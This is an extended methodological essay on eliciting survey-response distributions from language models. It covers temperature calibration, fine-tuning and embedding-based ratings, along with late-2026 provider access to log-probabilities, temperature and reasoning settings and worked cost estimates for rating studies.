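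A narrow distribution can still have an accurate mean. In the moral scenarios, the models' single ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 to 0.97. Comparing only means, as Samway and colleagues did with their four students, would not reveal the lack of spread.

### What a stated distribution measures

A stated distribution measures the model's estimate of how people answer, rather than how often the model itself would give each answer. The two can differ, since a model might estimate that 30% of adults oppose a vaccine but never oppose it when asked for its own view.

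By the triangle inequality, the average distance between two estimates is at least the difference between their average distances from the human answers. In Dillion and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on the family questions, the repeated answers and the stated percentages must therefore differ by at least 0.52 − 0.13 = 0.39 on average, so they can't both be estimates of the same distribution.

Some studies nevertheless treat stated distributions as the model's own opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, do this with 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They chose the method because it did best in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark ranked methods by how well they matched human groups, not the model's answers. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with the 66 countries and regions, 0.86 on Santurkar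 and colleagues' scale. This could mean that GPT-5's own opinions are the closest to people's, or only that it is best at estimating survey results. Repeatedly sampling its answers to the same questions would distinguish the two explanations.

This objection doesn't matter if the aim is to predict people's answers, but the results may have been in the model's training data. The Cooperative Election Study data came out in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o mini's training cutoff. The family survey is a better test because its data came out after both models' cutoffs, but it was the fifth round of the same module, so results from earlier rounds could have helped.

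Errors in stated distributions are also easier to predict. Gong and colleagues trained a regression to predict the error from the wording of the question and the group. On new questions, it explained 53% of the variation in Wasserstein distance for stated distributions. For simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than always predicting the average error.

### Simulating respondents one at a time

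Researchers can also describe each survey respondent to the model, rather than asking about a group, and combine the simulated answers. As with reasoning traces, the variance of the combined ratings is the sum of the variance between descriptions and the variance within them. Describing many different people adds variance between descriptions. But if the model always gives the same answer for a given description, the variance within descriptions is zero, whereas real people who fit the same description often disagree.

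The most accurate way to predict individuals can give the wrong result for the group. Suppose 80 of 100 people with the same description vote for one candidate and 20 for another. Predicting the first candidate for everyone is right for 80 people but gives a group result of 100 to 0. Drawing each prediction at random with 80 to 20 odds is, on average, right for only 68 people but gives the right group result.

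Ahnert and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for their eight methods using four surveys. Three asked about voting, in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth, a 2021 US survey, asked seven questions about social and cultural change on a five-point Likert scale. All prompts told the model to act as a political scientist predicting the respondent's answer.

| Group | Method | Result for each person |
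|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | First token | Probabilities of the options at the first token |
| | First token, restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked |
| | Supplied opening | Probabilities after "My answer is" |
| Restricted output | Choice | One option in JSON |
| | Reasoning and choice | Reasoning, then one option in JSON |
| | Stated distribution | A percentage for each option in JSON |
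| Free text | Classification | Free text, which the same model assigns to one option |
| | Distribution | Free text, which the same model converts to percentages |

For individuals, the restricted choice did best on most of the surveys. Token probabilities could match it with larger models but did poorly with smaller ones, partly because they produced more invalid answers. For groups, token probabilities were often worse than the other methods. The stated distribution did well on all three voting surveys but slightly worse than the restricted choice on the Likert survey, so evidence from voting questions may not transfer to rating scales. Reasoning did not consistently help with either task.

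Ahnert and colleagues recommend against methods based on token probabilities, but they tested only probabilities at the first token or after one fixed opening. They did not test the probabilities of the options inside the JSON answer, where the model makes the choice that did well in their experiment. Contreras read the probabilities of ratings inside JSON and found that they agreed almost perfectly with repeated sampling. The weakness may therefore come from the answer format rather than from token probabilities themselves.

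### Why more samples don't widen a narrow distribution

More samples give a more accurate estimate of the model's distribution, but they don't bring that distribution closer to the human one. In the example in the next table, a model has nearly the same mean as a population but less than half its spread. Ten thousand sampled answers would reproduce the model's distribution (second row) almost exactly, and its distance from the human distribution would still be about 0.55.

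| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% | 7% | 15% | 37% | 38% | 4.00 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Model, temperature 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 3.99 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Model, temperature 3 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 43.2% | 21.6% | 3.67 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| Temperature 3, mean kept | 1.9% | 5.4% | 16.0% | 45.5% | 31.3% | 3.99 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

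Raising the temperature to 3 gives about the right spread but lowers the mean by 0.32. With $\theta = 1/T$, the effect of temperature on the mean is

$$\frac{d\mu}{d\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \ln p_r)$$

where $p_r$ is the model's probability of rating $r$ at temperature 1, and the covariance is taken over the rescaled distribution. In the example, higher ratings tend to have higher log-probabilities, so the covariance is positive, and raising $T$, which reduces $\theta$, lowers the mean.

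*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes a correction that changes the spread without moving the mean:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\exp(\beta r_k)$$

A positive $\beta$ shifts probability toward higher ratings and a negative one toward lower ratings. A numerical search finds the value that restores the original mean, which is about 0.32 in the last row of the table. The correction slightly reduces the spread, so matching people's standard deviation exactly would require a temperature above 3.

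The paper tested this on World Values Survey questions in ten countries, with models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Each prompt described the values of a real respondent, based on that person's answers to other questions. These descriptions improved the predicted means, but the distributions remained much narrower than the human ones. Calibration brought them much closer. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, so the improvement did not come from fitting the answers being predicted.

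Meister and colleagues chose each temperature to minimise the error on the same human answers they used for evaluation, so the fall in GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 is an optimistic estimate. The Llama result is odd because a very high temperature should make the distribution nearly uniform, with an error close to 0.363, yet the best fit had an error of 0.469. Either the search covered too small a range of temperatures, or options missing from the reported tokens had a probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

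Fitting the temperature to human data replaces the model's own spread of answers with one taken from that data. Choosing a sampling temperature because it brings the model's answers closer to people's has the same effect, as happened with the offensive-language labels in Pavlovic and Poesio's study.

### Training on survey answers

Training changes the model so that its token probabilities match survey results. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers who already have some human answers could use the distribution of those answers directly, and that training needs to be compared with this alternative, which earlier work often didn't do.

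They tested this on 20 questions from each of five surveys. For each survey, they drew a small random sample of respondents for training and tried to predict the distribution in the full dataset. The average Wasserstein distances were:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The training sample itself | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
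| Training on token probabilities | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary training seems to give much better estimates than the untrained model, but they are little better than estimates taken directly from the training sample, and for Llama they were slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues add a second stage to ordinary training. They take pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as living in a city or in the countryside, and use all such pairs to estimate how that difference shifts the answers. They then apply the shift to the larger group's distribution and train the model to produce the resulting distribution for the smaller group. The method assumes that each characteristic has the same effect whatever a person's other characteristics are. They estimate that it reduces the number of human answers needed for a given accuracy by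 53% to 69%.

A trained model can also predict how people would answer questions for which there are no human answers yet. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on new questions, new populations or both, their method reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.378 to 0.208, so more than half of the original error remained.

After such training, the log-probability method and repeated sampling still measure the model's answer distribution, but the training has changed the model, so its answers aren't evidence of the original model's opinions.

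### Turning written answers into ratings

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had models play consumers and write a short statement about whether they would buy a product, instead of giving a number. They then used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to compare the statement with five reference statements, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The closer the statement was to a reference, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the more probability that rating received. They averaged the resulting distributions over six sets of reference statements.

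They compared this with two alternatives on 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human answers in total: asking the model for a rating directly, and asking the same model in a second request to rate the written statement. The table gives two measures of success. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative distributions. The other measure is the correlation between simulated and human mean ratings across products, as a percentage of the same correlation between two random halves of the human respondents.

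| Model and method | Distribution similarity | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct rating | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, rating of the written statement | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, text similarity | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct rating | 0.39 | about 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, rating of the written statement | 0.59 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text similarity | 0.80 | about 90% |

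When asked for a number, the models usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people chose 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s were still enough to rank the products fairly well.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the narrow distributions come from asking for numbers and are not a basic limitation of language models. Rating the written statement improved the distribution without any embeddings, which partly supports this conclusion. The evidence from text similarity is weaker, because that method uses a rule to convert text into probabilities instead of having the model choose a rating, and the rule creates some of the spread. Even a firm statement resembles several of the references, so a single answer produces a distribution over several ratings. That distribution depends on the embedding model and the wording of the references, as well as on the model that wrote the answer.

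A further test showed that a model can match the distribution of human answers without identifying which products people prefer. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received no demographic information about the consumers, its distribution similarity rose to 0.91, but it reached only 50% of the attainable correlation, compared with 92% when it had that information. The human means were all close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across surveys, so a model could match each survey's distribution by rating every product favourably.

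## Which providers allow each method, and what each costs

The log-probability method works only if the provider returns token probabilities, and repeated sampling is easiest to interpret when the researcher can set the temperature and turn reasoning off. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often offer none of these three options. Providers tightened access to log-probabilities because of published work on what they reveal about a model. Researchers can still sample answers from every model, but doing so costs more and gives them less control over what the samples measure.

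### Access in late 2026

In this table, a "fixed" temperature means that the provider ignores or rejects any value other than its own default.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Can reasoning be turned off? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off, probably for 20 tokens | Adjustable with reasoning off | Yes | 25 November 2026 |
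| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Fixed | No | 25 November 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | No documented option | Fixed | No | 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | No documented option | Probably fixed | No | 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No documented option | Unconfirmed | Yes, if the request uses no tools | 20 November 2026 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | Fixed | No | 25 October 2026 |
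| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Unconfirmed | Fixed | No | 15 November 2026 |
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own hardware | Every token | Any value | Depends on the model | December 2026 |

OpenAI requires developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, according to its guide *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, so they presumably accept these settings in that mode. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so requests to them must leave these settings out. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

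Requests for log-probabilities can fail even when the provider accepts the setting. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Every model returned the log-probability of the token it had chosen, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when users requested two or more alternatives. In a later test, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

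The log-probability of the chosen token is useful even when a provider doesn't return log-probabilities for the alternatives. Each sampled answer gives the exact probability of its rating, so a researcher needs to see a 4 only once to know how likely it is. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.20, ten requests would give the exact probabilities of ratings that together hold 90% of the probability on average. The rest must belong to the ratings that haven't appeared and to the leftover mass. This method is much more precise than estimating the probabilities by counting ten answers.

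Log-probabilities can also be missing when the request enforces an output format. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user got nine log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 for a plain reply and none when the request enforced a JSON schema. GPT-4.1 returned them even with the schema. Researchers who want to read the rating inside a JSON answer, as Contreras did, may therefore have to describe the format in the prompt instead of enforcing it.

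Anthropic's newest models are more restrictive. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Requests that supply the start of the answer return an error, so developers can't use the opening "My answer is" to get a rating first. The guide describes no option for log-probabilities.

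Claude Opus 5.5 also always reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't accept the setting that disables reasoning entirely, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists another setting that turns off reasoning at the start of a reply and leaves it on between tool calls. With that setting, a rating request that uses no tools should get an answer without reasoning. Researchers can query Anthropic's Models API to check which settings a model accepts.

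Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A forum user, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that the omission was intentional for all 3.X models. No official statement establishes whether Gemini 4 returns them.

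The option may soon disappear from the older models too. Since September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks changes to Google's documentation. On 1 December, Google announced that it would automatically route requests for these models elsewhere, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

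In July 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later models would no longer support temperature, top-p and top-k. The first two models ignore these settings, and future generations will return an error. Requests that supply the opening of the model's reply already return an error. Gemini 3.8 Flash offers low, medium and high reasoning, with no way to turn it off, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen also rejects the "minimal" level.

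Open-weight models are the most flexible option because researchers can run them on their own hardware and read every token probability. If a company hosts the model for them, the company decides what to return. Contreras obtained log-probabilities for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, but hosts can offer different options for the same model. Default sampling settings also need checking. A model listing in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives Google's hosted Gemma 4 models a default temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, and that threshold can remove rare ratings.

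### What researchers lose when the settings are fixed

A fixed temperature of 1 with no truncation would suit most studies, but researchers can't confirm the temperature from the answers alone. If the observed share of rating $k$ is $s_k$, then for any temperature $T$ there are logits that would produce exactly those shares:

$$z_k = T\ln s_k + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a model answers 4 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%. The logits for the two answers could differ by 1.39 with a temperature of 1, or by 0.69 with a temperature of 0.5. Drawing more samples would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

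AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the model's temperature must be 1.0 or unset and its top-p must be 0.99 or unset. This suggests that the model samples at temperature 1, perhaps with slight truncation. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's restrictions as unchanged. For OpenAI, one user in the forum thread about GPT-5.2 claims that newer models have a forced top-p of 0.98, on the grounds that requests with any other value used to fail.

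Truncation this slight has little effect on the mean when the model answers without reasoning. If it removes ratings with a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the mean of a five-point scale can change by at most $4\varepsilon$, which is 0.04 points at a threshold of 0.99 and 0.08 at 0.98. But it can remove rare ratings entirely, as a threshold of 0.98 would do to rating 1 in the example. When the model reasons first, truncation also applies to each token of the reasoning, so these limits no longer hold.

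Researchers can't vary the temperature on models that fix it. Costa and colleagues ran their main benchmark at temperature 0.1, so a researcher can't add Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.8 Flash to it under the same conditions. The problem is obvious if the provider returns an error, but if it ignores the setting, the request succeeds and the results can look valid.

Whether a temperature setting is rejected or ignored can depend on which company handles the request. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for a non-default temperature, according to a post in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that cites Anthropic's guide. But OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, ignores the setting for the same model without returning an error, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher who compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 through OpenRouter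 would find no difference and might conclude that the model's ratings are unusually stable. Researchers can check for this by taking a prompt whose answers vary at the default setting and repeating it 20 times at temperature 0. If the answers vary just as much, the setting has no effect.

When reasoning can't be turned off, the measurement also depends on how much the model reasons. Default levels differ: Fable 5.2 uses high effort and Opus 5.5 uses medium, and Firerun reports the same difference between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A comparison between models with different defaults therefore varies both the model and the reasoning effort. Setting both models to the same named level is better, although "low" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at different companies.

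Anthropic's models also control when and how much they reason, so some answers to a prompt may follow a long reasoning trace and others a short one or none. Instructions don't reliably prevent reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but not Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

Reasoning counts towards Anthropic's token limit, so if a rating study allows only a few tokens, enough for a digit, the reply can end before the rating appears. A somewhat higher limit can be worse, because it may cut off only the answers that required the most reasoning, and the remaining ratings would then overrepresent quick decisions. Researchers should set a generous limit and report how many replies reached it.

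Models can also change during a study. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A study that ran past that date with the same code would have combined answers from two models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and deprecated it seven weeks later. AWS promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027. Storing the date and the reported model version with every answer makes a change easier to detect.

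### The cost of 3,000 ratings

Costa and colleagues' design of 30 questions and 100 personas has 3,000 combinations. It takes 3,000 requests with log-probabilities and 30,000 with ten samples each. The total cost is

$$C = N\,n\left[t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + (t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{reason}})\,c_{\text{out}}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations, $n$ the number of requests for each, $t$ the number of tokens per request and $c$ the price per token. Reasoning tokens cost the same as other output tokens.

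OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for batch processing. Suppose each prompt has 300 tokens and each visible answer has 5. The costs would be:

| Method | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, no reasoning | 3,000 | 0.9 million | 0.015 million | $9.75 | $4.88 |
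| Ten samples, no reasoning | 30,000 | 9 million | 0.15 million | $97.50 | $48.75 |
| Ten samples, 200 reasoning tokens each | 30,000 | 9 million | 6.15 million | $397.50 | $198.75 |
| Ten samples, 1,000 reasoning tokens each | 30,000 | 9 million | 30.15 million | $1,597.50 | $798.75 |

Astra always reasons and returns no log-probabilities, so the first two rows are hypothetical for it. They show what the methods would cost on a model with the same prices but without those restrictions.

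Ten samples cost ten times as much as one request with log-probabilities. If the model uses 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, sampling costs 164 times as much. The number of reasoning tokens depends on the question and the effort level, so a short pilot is the only reliable way to find it.

Ten samples also give a less precise result for each combination. In the earlier example, an error of 0.05 on the mean required 330 samples. Drawing that many for every combination would cost about $3,218 without reasoning and $13,118 with 200 reasoning tokens. A study that needs only averages over all 3,000 combinations can use far fewer samples.

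The choice of model affects the cost as much as the method does. The next table shows the standard price of 30,000 sampled answers, using the same token assumptions. The price for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Carbon Is Generally Available* (2026), which reported that the price would double on 1 December.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 200 reasoning tokens | 1,000 reasoning tokens |
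|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $398 | $1,598 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $318 | $1,278 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $159 | $639 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $159 | $639 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $80 | $320 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $30 | $120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 / $0.50 | from $4 | from $16 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's price will double on 1 January 2027. The comparison is approximate because each model may split the same prompt into a different number of tokens.

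Batch processing suits this kind of study because the researcher doesn't need the answers immediately. Anthropic offers the same 50% saving as OpenAI, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. OpenAI's lowest usage tier allows three million tokens in the batch queue for Astra, so the researcher would have to submit the nine million input tokens in at least three parts. Sending the requests individually would take at least 15 minutes for the version with 200 reasoning tokens, given a limit of a million tokens a minute.

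Prompt caching lowers the price of text that many requests share. The provider stores its calculations for the start of the prompt and charges less to reuse them. The answers stay independent because the model still generates a new one each time, unlike with a cache of complete responses. But short prompts may not qualify. Gemini 4 Hydrogen requires at least 4,096 input tokens, far more than the 300 assumed here.

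Caching matters more if each persona is a long text, such as an interview of 5,000 tokens. With ten samples per question, each interview appears in 300 requests. At Astra's prices, the interviews alone would cost $1,500 without caching. If the first request stores the text at $12.50 per million tokens and the other 299 reuse it at $1, the cost falls to $156. On Fable 5.2, where storing costs $10 per million tokens and reusing costs $0.20, it falls from $1,200 to $35. Caching saves less with the log-probability method because each interview appears in only 30 requests. At Astra's prices, the cost of the interviews would fall from $150 to $21.

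These savings require putting the interview before the question in the prompt, and each persona's requests should be sent close together. OpenAI's guide gives a cache lifetime of 30 minutes. Waiting for the first answer before sending the rest also helps, since requests sent at the same moment may each be billed at full price.

Google no longer supports requesting several answers at once in Gemini 3 and later models. In older Gemini models, this setting saved money because the researcher paid for the prompt only once. At the prices in the first cost table, it would reduce the cost of ten samples without reasoning from $97.50 to $16.50.

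### Studies that use different methods for different models

A study can use log-probabilities for the models that return them and repeated sampling for the rest. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) compared 35 models with 2,046 people in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, using 4,407 statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For each statement, they asked whether the respondent agreed and whether most other people would.

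Researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to treat a model as either one respondent or a population. For one respondent, they took the more likely answer and scored how often it matched the human majority and how often the model correctly predicted that majority. The geometric mean of the two scores was highest for Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, at 82.3%. For a population, they read a 90% probability of "yes", for example, as 90% of simulated people agreeing. The resulting statement scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at most, compared with 0.60 between different groups of people.

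The 35 models included GPT-5. OpenAI returned no log-probabilities for it, so its probabilities had to come from sampled answers. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* describe the same restriction for every OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview. With two questions per statement, one model needs 8,814 requests with log-probabilities and 88,140 with ten samples per question.

The effect of this substitution depends on the statistic. When a study uses only the more likely answer, sampling causes errors mainly on close questions. If the true probability of "yes" is 60%, ten samples will point to "no" about 27% of the time, with ties broken at random. If it is 90%, they will do so less than 0.1% of the time. Sampling also lowers correlations only slightly. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" have a variance of 0.10 across statements, and the average variance of a single answer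 is also 0.10, estimating the probabilities from ten samples would lower a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.41.

Divergences are more sensitive to sample size, and small samples inflate them. If two models' answers are equally similar to people's, the model measured with ten samples will appear less similar than the one measured with log-probabilities. Proprietary models are more likely to need sampling, so in a study that uses both methods, this error can look like a difference between proprietary and open-weight models.

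To give all the models the same amount of sampling noise, the researcher can use a random number generator to draw ten answers from the measured distribution of each model with log-probabilities, then use those answers to calculate the divergence. This is inexpensive because the draws require no further requests. Tokens that aren't ratings should stay in the distribution as a separate category, so that the simulated answers can include refusals as the real ones do. The exact distributions are still available for questions about a single model.

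But simulated draws can't correct for one model reasoning before it answers when the other doesn't. If GPT-6 Luna supplies log-probabilities with reasoning off and Claude Fable 5.2 supplies sampled answers with reasoning on, a difference in their ratings could come from any combination of the model, the measurement method and the reasoning.

When comparing models, it is therefore usually better to sample each one the same number of times, with the same prompt and parsing rules. Where possible, reasoning should be either on for every model or off for every model. If one model's reasoning can't be turned off, the study would need to turn it on for the rest.

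The extra cost can be modest because the reasoning models already account for most of the bill. Suppose a study uses the 30-by-100 design on ten models, all at Astra's prices. Six return log-probabilities without reasoning, and the other four always use 200 reasoning tokens.

| Design | Six models | Four reasoning models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for six, ten samples for four | $58.50 | $1,590 | $1,648.50 |
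| Ten samples for every model | $585 | $1,590 | $2,175 |
| Ten samples for every model, all with reasoning | $2,385 | $1,590 | $3,975 |

Sampling all ten models adds 32% to the cost of the mixed design. Using reasoning in all of them more than doubles that design's cost, so some researchers will still prefer to mix methods. They can then compare sampling with log-probabilities on a model that allows both. Collecting 50 answers to each of 300 randomly chosen combinations takes 15,000 requests, which cost about $49 at the same prices without reasoning. If the sampled ratings match the log-probabilities, the difference in method is less likely to explain differences between the other models, although this test can't rule out an effect of reasoning.
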